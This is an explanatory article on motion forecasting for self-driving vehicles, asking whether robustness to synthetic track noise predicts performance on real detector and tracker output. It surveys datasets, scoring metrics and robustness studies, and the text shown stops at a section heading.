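# Does robustness to synthetic noise carry over to real perception errors in motion forecasting?

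## What does a motion forecaster receive, and how is it scored?

Motion forecasting predicts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these predictions to plan. Whether it can pull out at a junction, for example, depends more on where oncoming traffic will be in four seconds than on where that traffic is now. Robots that move among people need predictions for the same reason. The model that makes them is called a motion forecaster. It takes the recent tracks of the surrounding agents, often with a map, and returns their possible future positions.

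Researchers mostly train and test forecasters on curated tracks, which are object histories that human annotators or offline software have cleaned up. A car on the road has only the output of its own detector and tracker, which miss some objects, invent others and misplace many of the rest. To test for robustness, researchers often damage the curated tracks by adding random noise to positions, deleting observations or swapping identities. It is an open question whether robustness to such synthetic perturbation carries over to perception noise, the errors that real detectors and trackers make on sensor data. If it does not, a forecaster can pass the synthetic test and still do badly on the road, where using real tracks greatly reduces accuracy.

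### From the sensors to the planner

As an example, a hatchback is 30 m ahead of a self-driving vehicle and slowing for a junction. The vehicle's sensors detect it first. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used driving dataset, recorded by vehicles with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar swept the scene 20 times a second. A lidar like this would record the hatchback as a patch of points, mostly on its rear.

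The detector turns points and pixels into boxes, each with a class, position, size, heading and confidence. It uses only a short stretch of sensor data, at most the last half second under the rules of the nuScenes detection task. Its output doesn't link an object's current box to its earlier ones, so the tracker compares new boxes with existing tracks and gives each track an arbitrary identity number, such as 17 for a hatchback. If the hatchback disappears behind a parked lorry and reappears, the tracker may resume track 17 or start a new track, 23, with no history.

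Next comes the forecaster. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write its task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1:t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h:t})$$

where $o$ stands for the observations of the last $T_h$ seconds and $\hat{s}$ for the predicted states over the next $T_f$ seconds. In the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) list what goes into $o$: the past states of the agent in question, the past states of its neighbours, a detailed map with lanes and traffic lights, and sometimes extras such as congestion. They also describe forecasters that skip the tracks and work directly from raw sensor data. Perturbing tracks makes sense only for a forecaster that takes tracks as input.

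*Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) provides 5 seconds of history, at ten positions a second, and the forecaster must predict the next 6 seconds. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which provides about one second of history for a forecast of the next 8 seconds. A car that slows at a junction may turn or go straight on, so the forecaster returns several possible futures, commonly five or six, usually with a probability for each. The planner then chooses a path for the self-driving vehicle that fits these futures.

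### How curated tracks are made

In a dataset the same hatchback looks tidier, and how much tidier depends on the dataset.

Expert annotators for nuScenes marked every object with a box twice per second and tracked it through the whole 20-second scene. They kept the box wherever at least one lidar or radar point fell on the object, and the annotations then went through several rounds of checking. A single point gives a detector very little information, so the annotations probably include many cars that a detector would miss.

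The Waymo dataset holds over 570 hours of driving, too much to label by hand, so Ettinger and colleagues labeled it with an "offboard" system, which runs after the drive rather than in real time. A detector proposes boxes in each lidar frame, and a tracker links them through the sequence. A refinement network takes all the boxes and points for one object, from every frame in its track, and outputs a consistent set of corrected boxes. The stated purpose was to remove perception noise so that researchers could concentrate on how road users behave. Some time steps still have no valid measurement because of range or occlusion, and a flag marks them.

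Argoverse 2 is the least curated of the three. Its forecasting tracks come from a tracking algorithm, and Wilson and colleagues state in the datasheet that the tracks contain errors typical of a real-time tracker. The team suppressed short-lived tracks, smoothed the positions over time and resampled everything at exactly 10 Hz. They kept the raw data but did not publish them. Gaussian noise added to Argoverse 2 is therefore added to any tracker error that remained after smoothing.

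The main advantage of offline processing over processing on a moving car is hindsight. When the hatchback goes behind the lorry, the onboard software has to estimate whether it is still there, while offline software can use the whole recording to join the track from before to the track after. A car seen only from behind has an uncertain length, and so an uncertain centre, until a later frame shows its side. Argoverse's *Overview* describes using hindsight in this way for the separate Argoverse 2 sensor dataset, where the annotation software fits each box to the lidar returns from an entire tracking sequence. Suppressing short-lived tracks takes hindsight too, because nobody can tell when a phantom object first appears that it will vanish three frames later. Offline software could in principle also merge recordings from other vehicles that passed the same junction, though the three steps in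 the Waymo system use only the one lidar sequence.

The choice of which agents to score cleans the data further. Argoverse 2 scores only agents that the tracker observed for the full 11 seconds. This excludes any car that the tracker lost partway through, even if it mattered to the self-driving vehicle at the time.

### Distance scores

The usual scores compare forecast positions with the positions that the agent went on to occupy. Write $s_t$ for the true position at future step $t$, and $\hat{s}^k_t$ for the position in the $k$-th of $K$ forecasts, with $T$ future steps in all. Then, for one agent,

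$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{s}^k_t - s_t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_k \lVert \hat{s}^k_T - s_T \rVert$$

The minADE is the average distance in metres between the best forecast and the true path, and the minFDE is the distance at the final step. Benchmarks report the mean of each over agents. Only the best of the $K$ forecasts counts, so a model can lower its minADE by making more forecasts, and two values are comparable only at the same $K$.

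The miss rate is the share of agents whose minFDE exceeds a limit. Argoverse 2 sets the limit at 2 m. *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) uses 4 m on nuScenes. Ettinger and colleagues increase the limit with the agent's speed and with how far ahead the forecast looks. They also set separate limits along and across the direction of travel, because a forecast that is 3 m too far down the lane is a less serious error than one in the wrong lane.

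### Matching tracks to true agents

All of these formulas require matching each forecast to its true future. For curated tracks, the dataset's own identities provide the match. A real tracker assigns its own IDs, such as "track 17", which don't correspond to the identities in the annotations.

Xu and colleagues add a step that matches tracked agents to true agents. They measure the distance between the centres of every tracked agent and every true agent at the current moment. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. Pairs more than 2 m apart do not count. The evaluator can then compare the forecast for track 17 with the true future of the hatchback.

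The match depends only on current positions. If track 17 had followed a different car until half a second ago and then jumped to the hatchback, the match would still hold. The forecaster would be extrapolating from another car's history, and the tracking error would appear in the results as forecast error. Matching rules also differ between research groups. Wang and colleagues mention one method that pairs boxes by their overlap and another that uses the 2 m distance, and they call for a common protocol. Until there is one, absolute scores from different papers are hard to compare.

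### A small example

Suppose the hatchback, a taxi and a van are moving near the vehicle. The tracker outputs one track for the hatchback, one for the taxi and one that matches no real object, and it misses the van. For each matched car, the table gives the errors of the better of two forecasts at three future steps.

| Track | True car | Distance now | Forecast errors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
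| 4 | taxi | 0.5 m | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 m | 0.9 |
| 9 | none | – | – | 0.8 |
| 17 | hatchback | 1.0 m | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 m | 0.6 |
| none | van | – | – | – |

The taxi has a minADE of 1.0 m and the hatchback 2.0 m, so the mean is 1.5 m. The mean minFDE is 2.25 m, and the miss rate at 4 m is zero. None of these numbers includes the van or the phantom track.

If a better detector finds the van but the forecaster predicts its motion poorly, with errors of 2, 6 and 10 m, the mean minADE rises to 3.0 m and a third of the cars are misses. The score is twice as bad even though the vehicle has more information than before. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) object that distance scores assume the same set of detected objects for every method, which isn't true when the methods do their own detecting. Some earlier work tried to fix this by comparing methods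 at a fixed recall, the share of true objects found. Peri and colleagues point out that a model can inflate its score under that rule by giving the highest confidence to parked cars, which make up more than 60% of the cars in nuScenes, and predicting that they stay put.

### Forecasting average precision

Their alternative borrows from object detection. A forecast counts as correct only if it passes two tests: the track must lie close to a true agent now, and the best of its forecasts must end close to where that agent ends up. Every other forecast is a false positive. The evaluator sorts the forecasts by confidence, goes down the list and computes at each step

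$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct so far}}{\text{forecasts so far}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct so far}}{\text{all true agents}}$$

The area under the curve of precision against recall is the forecasting average precision. The mean over object classes is mAPf.

In the nuScenes protocol of Xu and colleagues the limits are 2 m for the current position and 4 m for the final one. With the original three tracks, the taxi comes first and passes both tests, so precision is 1 and recall 1/3. Phantom track 9 pulls precision down to 1/2. The hatchback passes as well and brings both precision and recall to 2/3. Recall stops there, because nobody found the van. The area is

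$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.56$$

Without the phantom, the score would be 0.67, and more accurate forecasts for the taxi and the hatchback could not raise it further while the van stays undetected. With the phantom, the score stays at 0.56 even if the detector finds the van, provided the van's forecast ends 10 m off and has a lower confidence than the others. An undetected car and a car with a useless forecast therefore lower this score equally here, whereas minADE is better when the van is missed.

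Peri and colleagues average the score over several distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 m for the current position and from 1 to 8 m for the final one. They also average over parked cars, cars moving straight, and cars turning or otherwise moving non-linearly, so that the parked majority doesn't dominate. Xu and colleagues use fixed limits, average over cars, trucks and buses, and evaluate only true agents with a complete, moving future. Unlike these scores, the Waymo benchmark's "mAP" tests whether a model's confidences are sensible for agents whose tracks the dataset supplies, so it doesn't count undetected agents.

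Forecasting average precision also has limitations. It counts a forecast as correct whether its final error is 0.1 m or 3.9 m, and the score changes when only the detector changes. Evaluating how a forecaster copes with bad tracks requires both mAPf, to measure what the whole system missed or falsely detected, and the distance scores, to measure how well the forecaster predicted the agents it was given.

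### Scores for the tracks themselves

Two older measures describe the quality of the input. Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008) defined them in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) counts three kinds of error over all frames, and multiple object tracking precision (MOTP) is the mean distance between matched tracks and true objects:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false positives} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true objects}}, \qquad \text{MOTP} = \frac{\text{sum of matched distances}}{\text{number of matches}}$$

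The example's single frame has one miss (the van) and one false positive (track 9), so MOTA is 0.33. MOTP is 0.75 m. If the hatchback had carried a different track number in the previous frame, the identity switch would lower MOTA to 0. More errors would make it negative, as Stone Soup's *CLEAR MOT Metrics* documentation notes.

On nuScenes plain MOTA often came out at zero, and Caesar and colleagues adopted a version that allows for recall. With $P$ true objects and a recall of $r$,

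$$\text{sMOTA}_r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{IDS}_r + \text{FP}_r + \text{FN}_r - (1-r)P}{rP}\right)$$

where IDS, FP and FN are identity switches, false positives and misses. The term $(1-r)P$ takes out the misses that a recall of $r$ implies anyway. The main tracking score averages this over 40 recall levels. They also added the time until a tracker first picks up an object and the longest gap in its track. Both bear on forecasting, since MOTA charges the same for ten scattered missing frames as for ten in a row, and a gap of ten frames is a full second of history at 10 Hz.

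### Open loop and closed loop

Standard benchmarks compute these scores in open loop, meaning the forecaster runs on a recorded drive and its outputs don't affect its later inputs. In closed loop, the forecasts influence how the vehicle drives, which changes what the forecaster receives next. If a phantom car makes the planner brake, the vehicle reaches the junction later, its sensors record the hatchback from another angle, and the detector makes different mistakes from then on. Closed-loop testing can show whether the vehicle crashes or gets stuck, but it needs a simulator or a real road, while open-loop testing needs only recordings.

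Open-loop distance scores also weight every agent equally. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a poor forecast for a car veering away from the vehicle may not affect its plan, but an equally poor forecast for a car cutting across its path could lead to a collision.

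## What would it mean for robustness to carry over?

Suppose a forecaster's error grows by only 10% when its developers add Gaussian noise to curated tracks. They might conclude that the error will also grow by about 10% on tracks from a real perception system, or that the forecaster will do better on those tracks than a rival whose error grew by 30% with the added noise. If they had trained it on noisy tracks, they might also expect that training to help on real ones. These claims about the size of the error increase, the ranking of models and the gain from training are all called robustness, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

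Most evidence on such claims comes from computer vision, where researchers have long compared artificial image corruptions with real photographs. Their results conflict, largely because they measured different things.

### A measure for each claim

Write $E_{\text{cur}}(f)$, $E_{\text{syn}}(f)$ and $E_{\text{real}}(f)$ for the mean minFDE of forecaster $f$ on curated tracks, on synthetically perturbed tracks and on tracks from a real detector and tracker, always for the same agents. The measure for level is a ratio of losses:

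$$R(f) = \frac{E_{\text{syn}}(f) - E_{\text{cur}}(f)}{E_{\text{real}}(f) - E_{\text{cur}}(f)}$$

At $R = 1$ the synthetic test predicts the loss on real tracks exactly, while at $R = 0.2$ the real loss is five times what the test predicted. Vision papers often divide the loss by the clean score, as *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) does for both artificial corruptions and naturally different images. This division doesn't affect $R$, because the clean score cancels.

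Ranking needs several models. Order them by error under synthetic perturbation and again on real tracks, and let $d_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s two places. With $n$ models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Many vision studies instead report Pearson's correlation, which has the same range but measures how close the scores lie to a straight line.

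For the gain, take a forecaster $f$ and a version $f^+$ that differs only in having trained on synthetic perturbation. The share of the gap that the training closes in condition $c$, synthetic or real, is

$$G_c = \frac{E_c(f) - E_c(f^+)}{E_c(f) - E_{\text{cur}}(f)}$$

There is a precedent in 3D object detection. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) adapted lidar detectors to data from a different sensor and region without using labels from there. It reported closing 16% to 75% of the gap between an unadapted detector and one trained on labels from the new region. For forecasters, the natural upper reference is the error on curated tracks, which shows what the model can do with clean input.

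### An example with invented numbers

The table gives the minFDE in metres of three imaginary forecasters, and of forecaster A after training with noise.

| Forecaster | Curated tracks | Gaussian noise | Real tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| A, trained with noise | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.0 |

A, B and C rank in the same order under noise and on real tracks, so $r_s = 1$. The level matches poorly, with ratios between 0.2 and 0.27. Training with noise closes 75% of A's gap under noise but none of it on real tracks, so the gain does not carry over.

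A noise test can also predict the average loss correctly and still favor the wrong forecaster. Let forecasters D and E both have an error of 1.0 m on curated tracks. D's error rises to 1.9 m under a stronger noise and to 2.1 m on real tracks, while E's rises to 2.1 m and 1.9 m. The mean loss is 1.0 m in both conditions, but the noise test favors D, and E has the lower error on real tracks. Similarly, if noise training had brought A's error on real tracks down to 1.6 m, it would have closed 40% of the gap, even though the noise itself accounts for only a fifth of the real loss.

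Level is also the easiest of the three to get right, because a developer chooses the strength of the noise and can raise it until the synthetic loss equals the real loss. A ratio of 1 then reflects only that tuning, unless it also holds for forecasters or drives that weren't used in the tuning.

### No transfer and negative transfer

The last row of the table shows no transfer, meaning a gain under synthetic perturbation but none, within a stated margin, under perception noise. With a margin of 5% of the gap, an error of 2.03 m on real tracks would still count as no transfer. Training that fails on both kinds of noise does not count, because it has no synthetic gain to carry over. A small test that finds no significant gain under perception noise is not enough to establish no transfer, since it may be too imprecise to detect one.

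If the noise-trained version of A had an error of 2.3 m on real tracks, that would be negative transfer, with $G_{\text{real}} = -30\%$. The term comes from research on transfer learning, where a model uses data from one task or setting to learn another. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) applies it when the source data or knowledge reduces performance on the target. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) objects that most authors used the term informally and proposes a formal definition. *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning* (2021) says negative transfer occurs when the error is higher with the transferred knowledge than without it.

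To tell whether robustness carries over, we have to compare a forecaster trained with synthetic noise to the same forecaster trained without it, testing both on the same real tracks. A forecaster trained with noise will usually do worse on real tracks than on curated ones, but that drop is not negative transfer.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Forecaster A ranks first under noise and on real tracks, but it also ranks first on curated tracks. The perfect rank correlation may therefore only reflect that A is a better forecaster. If so, the noise test added no information beyond the ordinary benchmark.

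Image classification has the same problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the standard treatment. Its models are now old, but its method is still useful. In the paper's example, one classifier falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test images to 75% on a different set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still one point more accurate on the new images, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, while the first classifier's fell by only 5.

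To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the standard ones, after a logit transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Write $\beta$ for that prediction. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

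$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy on the standard images and $\text{acc}_2$ the accuracy on the new ones. An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero, whatever its accuracy. A model can have positive $\rho$ and still be worse than the model it was derived from, so they added relative robustness, which is the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a training method or other intervention brings. The numerator of $G_{\text{real}}$ is the same comparison.

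They tested 204 models in 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to fool the model, and 38 image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The natural conditions used unmodified pictures, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

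Among the nonstandard models, the Pearson correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. The correlation between corruptions and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, was −0.01. Corruptions correlated more strongly with two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. These correlations remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, which makes them a much harder test than checking whether models with high ordinary accuracy also do well on the other datasets.

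A newer experiment gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training vision transformers, a type of image model. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, one fine-tuned model scored 0.755 and one trained from scratch scored 0.722, both above three distilled models at about 0.71. The models ranked differently on natural shifts. Only one model was fine-tuned and only one was trained from scratch, so another training run might change the result.

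### Why other studies found strong correlations

*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) used 21 models and five natural test sets. It reports a correlation of 0.857 between losses on ImageNet-C and losses on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.24 for a similar set of corruptions and the same natural images.

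Part of the difference must come from the choice of models, but the studies also measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. They note that this is fair only for comparing models with similar clean accuracy, and say that theirs qualify. Yet their models include a ResNet-18 and a much larger ResNeXt-101 trained with additional data. In the tables of Taori and colleagues, models of these types score 69.8% and 84.2% on standard ImageNet, and lose about 35 and 21 points under corruption. If the stronger model also loses less accuracy on new photographs, the two drops will correlate even if robustness to corruptions is unrelated to robustness to new photographs.

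The same doubt applies to the most encouraging result for driving. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary weather. The models covered 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part that extracts image features). They scored each on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions and on ACDC, which contains real driving images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

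Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 between models' mean scores under corruption and their scores on ACDC. This supports the ranking claim in its raw form, since models that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. But they did not subtract what each model's clean score would predict, and their models range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). Much of the correlation could therefore come from some models being better overall. The larger benchmark behind the study, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), does show that segmentation models with higher clean scores also tend to score higher under corruption. The study's conclusion that developers need not collect images in bad conditions goes too far.

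Both kinds of correlation are valid, but they suit different purposes. Someone who has to pick one of 26 models for a car wants the best raw score in fog, whatever the reason for it, and the corruption test helps somewhat with that choice. Showing that a method makes models robust requires measuring effective robustness or comparing the same model with and without the method.

### Averages and single corruptions

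The correlation in the segmentation study was strong on average but varied widely between conditions. It was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog and 0.270 between changed brightness and real night. Synthetic frost predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680, so a perturbation named after a real condition is evidently not always the best substitute for it.

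Taori and colleagues found a similar spread, with no single corruption predicting every natural shift well. Effective robustness to Gaussian pixel noise correlated at only 0.08 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but at 0.71 on a test that scores each model on the worst frame in a short stretch of video. For changed brightness, the correlations were 0.56 on ImageNetV2 and 0.22 on the video test.

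Synthetic test suites correlated better with the natural test sets when they covered more kinds of corruption. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, grouping two together when training on one also made a model robust to the other. Across their 21 models, losses under corruptions from the same category had a mean correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for different categories. Among thousands of randomly assembled test suites, those with six corruptions from only two categories had a mean correlation of 0.668 with the natural test sets, while those with six corruptions from all six categories reached 0.716. Suites with three corruptions from each category reached 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

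Variety helped a little, but not in every case. On ImageNetV2, the balanced suites did worse than ImageNet-C (0.785 against 0.857), and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

### When errors build up over time

A classifier or segmentation model processes each image separately, so a bad frame doesn't affect its output on the next one. A monocular simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) system, by contrast, estimates the path of a moving camera from its video while building a map of the surroundings. Each estimate depends on earlier ones, so a small mistake in one frame can distort the rest of the estimated path.

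Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, ran three such systems on 115 corrupted versions of one drive. They mainly compared two learned systems: DPVO, which works within a short window of recent frames, and DROID-SLAM, which also refines its estimates over the whole history. They scored the systems by the distance between the estimated path and the true path.

Which system did better depended on the type of corruption. With simple changes to the image, such as noise, blur or brightness, DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 comparisons with corruptions that take account of the scene's depth, such as rain that hides distant objects more than near ones. It also had the lower error in 14 of 15 comparisons that combined two effects, such as rain and low contrast.

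They compared the combined effects with real drives in rain, in winter and in the evening. DROID-SLAM was better by 18 m in synthetic rain and 16 m in real rain. It was also better by 2 m in synthetic fog and 5 m on the real winter drive. In the evening condition, DROID-SLAM was better by 6 m in the synthetic test, but DPVO was better by 11 m on the real drive. The ranking carried over in two of three conditions, which is weak evidence because, with only two systems, a coin toss would get each condition right half the time. The real drives also followed different routes from the one used in the synthetic tests, and even on clean video the better system changed with the route, so the route as well as the light may have affected the evening result.

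Thomas and colleagues found that no synthetic setting predicted the absolute error on the real drives. More severe corruption did not reliably increase the error. For example, DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 m to 88 m as synthetic rain went from the mildest to the heaviest setting.

A loss can also mislead when it leaves out failed runs. The third system, the older ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable path in 26 of 63 attempts with simple image corruptions, while the learned systems always returned one, however inaccurate. A mean error over the successful runs would make ORB-SLAM2 look better than it is, just as minADE does for a forecasting system that never detects the difficult van. Thomas and colleagues therefore reported the share of usable runs before any error.

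### Did training on corruptions help?

The best evidence on gains in this group again comes from Taori and colleagues, who included versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained on different corruptions. Training on a mixture of Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and compression raised average accuracy under corruption from 42.1% to 51.8%. It also brought a real gain of 5.0 points on one of the sets of video frames.

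The training almost certainly lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2. It cut accuracy on standard images from 76.1% to 72.7%, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by only 0.4 points, too little to make up for the loss. So the same training helped on one kind of natural image and probably hurt on another. Even among synthetic corruptions, most of these networks became robust mainly to the ones they had trained on.

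A synthetic test can help rank models on real data even when training on the same corruption brings no gain there. Models that coped well with changed brightness tended to have higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but training a network on changed brightness did not produce that robustness. Some common cause, perhaps more varied training data, may have made certain models good at both.

DeepAugment and AugMix are augmentation methods that train models on heavily distorted images. Combining them gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. But the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts was training on larger and more varied datasets, and even that did not always work.

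### From images to tracks

None of these correlations can serve as an estimate for motion forecasters, because Gaussian noise on pixels is very different from Gaussian noise on positions. A noisy photograph of a car usually still shows the car, and a better network can learn to recognise it. But if the detector misses the car, the forecaster gets no track, and making the forecaster more robust won't recover it.

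Forecasters also fall between the stateless and the stateful systems. A forecaster that starts afresh from the last few seconds of history does not carry its own mistakes forward as SLAM does, but the tracker that supplies its input does. Noise added to finished tracks bypasses that tracker. The SLAM results are therefore a reason to doubt that independent noise at each time step will rank forecasters correctly, but they don't prove that it won't.

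The methods carry over better than the numbers. Effective robustness works for forecasting errors with the sign reversed, because a lower error is better:

$$\rho(f) = \beta(E_{\text{cur}}(f)) - E_{\text{real}}(f)$$

Fitting the line $\beta$ requires many forecasters trained without noise. Taori and colleagues had 78 models for theirs. With only a handful, a fitted line means little, and listing each model's error on curated, perturbed and real tracks side by side is more informative. Having few models also weakens the ranking claim. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still match exactly one time in six with three models, and one time in 24 with four.

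Forecasting researchers can make a more controlled comparison than vision researchers can. ACDC and the real SLAM drives differ from their synthetic counterparts in scene and route as well as weather, so nobody can say exactly how much of any difference in results is due to the weather. A forecaster can be run twice on the same drive, with the same agents and true futures, changing only the tracks.

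## How do forecasters fare under synthetic noise?

Robustness studies report that synthetic perturbations increase forecasters' error by anywhere from under 1% to more than 1,400%. Much of that range comes from the choice of perturbation, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which perturbation was used.

### The perturbations in use

The simplest perturbation adds an independent random error to each value at each time step:

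$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi et al., 2026) lists earlier studies that used position noise with a σ of 0.2 to 0.5 m. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem et al., 2026) adds noise with a σ of 0.05 to 0.50 to positions, speeds, accelerations and gaps between vehicles.

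Independent position errors of half a metre are small relative to a car, but they can cause large errors in estimated speed. If a forecaster calculates speed from two successive positions $\Delta t$ seconds apart, its speed error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\Delta t$. With σ = 0.5 m and ten positions a second, that is 7 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s could appear to travel at 3 m/s in one frame and 17 m/s in the next. With two positions a second, as in the nuScenes annotations, the standard deviation is only 1.4 m/s. A forecaster that has learned to average over a longer history reduces the error further.

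Other studies make the noise grow with distance, since sensors locate far objects less precisely. Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Noise*, set

$$\sigma_S = 0.001 \times d$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object in metres. The hatchback 30 m ahead gets a position error of about 3 cm. The same number serves for speed in metres per second and heading in radians, so an object at 140 m gets 14 cm of position noise and 8° of heading noise. *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026), which concerns searching driving videos and not forecasting, instead multiplies a vehicle's distance by a random factor drawn from $\mathcal{N}(1, (P/100)^2)$. At $P = 5$ the hatchback's distance would be off by about 1.5 m, fifty times as much.

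Heading errors can also take the form of a fixed offset, $\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \delta$, with $\delta$ as large as 90°.

To simulate missed detections, researchers delete each observation with some probability $p$, or delete everything except the latest one, as if the detector had only just found the object. Independent deletion rarely produces long gaps. Even at $p = 0.6$, the chance that a given run of ten observations is entirely deleted is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. The video-retrieval study therefore also removes detections in one continuous block.

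The same study creates false agents by adding detections that last one to five frames, with boxes copied from real objects and slightly changed. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that inserted random dummy agents into scenes. The dummies influenced the forecasts about as much as real neighbours did, which suggested that the forecasters made little use of the real ones.

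Studies can simulate identity errors by splitting a track at a random point and giving the second part a new number, or by linking one object's history to another's. *SHARP* (2026) applies the second method to a forecaster that processes a drive in short windows and carries information from one to the next. Randomizing 80% of the links between objects raised its minADE on Argoverse 2 only from 0.63 to 0.65 m. But the positions stayed correct, so the forecaster could still use them, whereas in a real identity switch the track can jump from one car to another.

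### Faults seen on a real vehicle

Researchers often don't justify the size of the noise they add, but Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) based the perturbations in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* on faults they encountered while running forecasters in a real vehicle. These faults were missing maps, late detection of road users, and large errors in measured heading.

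They reproduced extreme forms of these faults on the Waymo dataset by removing the whole map, keeping only the latest observation, or rotating the target's last heading by 90°. Then they retrained each forecaster on the original data plus a perturbed copy and tested it again. The table gives the minADE in metres for the two faults that affect tracks. The LSTM is a simple recurrent network that uses neither the map nor the neighbours.

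| Forecaster | Original data | Late detection | Late detection, retrained | Wrong heading | Wrong heading, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.16 | 9.44 | 9.37 | 23.45 | 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 3.96 | 1.75 | 18.74 | 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.49 | 2.40 | 20.70 | 1.31 |

A wrong heading was by far the worst fault, raising the error of MultiPath++ by 1,445%. Forecasters commonly rotate the whole scene so that the target faces a standard direction, so a 90° heading error turns the road and all the neighbours sideways. With this fault, all three learned models did worse than a constant-velocity formula, which doesn't use the heading and had an error of 8.83 m.

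Retraining almost eliminated this loss for two of the three models, but the test was easy for a retrained model. The offset was always 90°, and the earlier positions still showed which way the target was moving, so a network could learn to recognise this one fault and ignore the heading when it occurred. MultiPath++ even did slightly better with the wrong heading than with the right one (1.31 against 1.33 m). Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues left other severities to later work. With late detections, retraining helped MotionCNN considerably and the other two hardly at all, perhaps because they had little information left without the history.

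A year later, *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 papers and found that perturbing the data was the most common strategy for both testing and improving robustness. Many of the perturbations were adversarial, meaning that an algorithm searched for small changes to the tracks that would make the forecasts less accurate. The survey concludes that training on perturbed tracks tends to make forecasts on clean tracks worse. The evidence from Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues is more mixed. Across their eight retrained models, including those trained without a map, the error on the original data rose for four and fell for four, with changes ranging from a 16% increase to a 4% decrease.

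### Why similar noise can give different results

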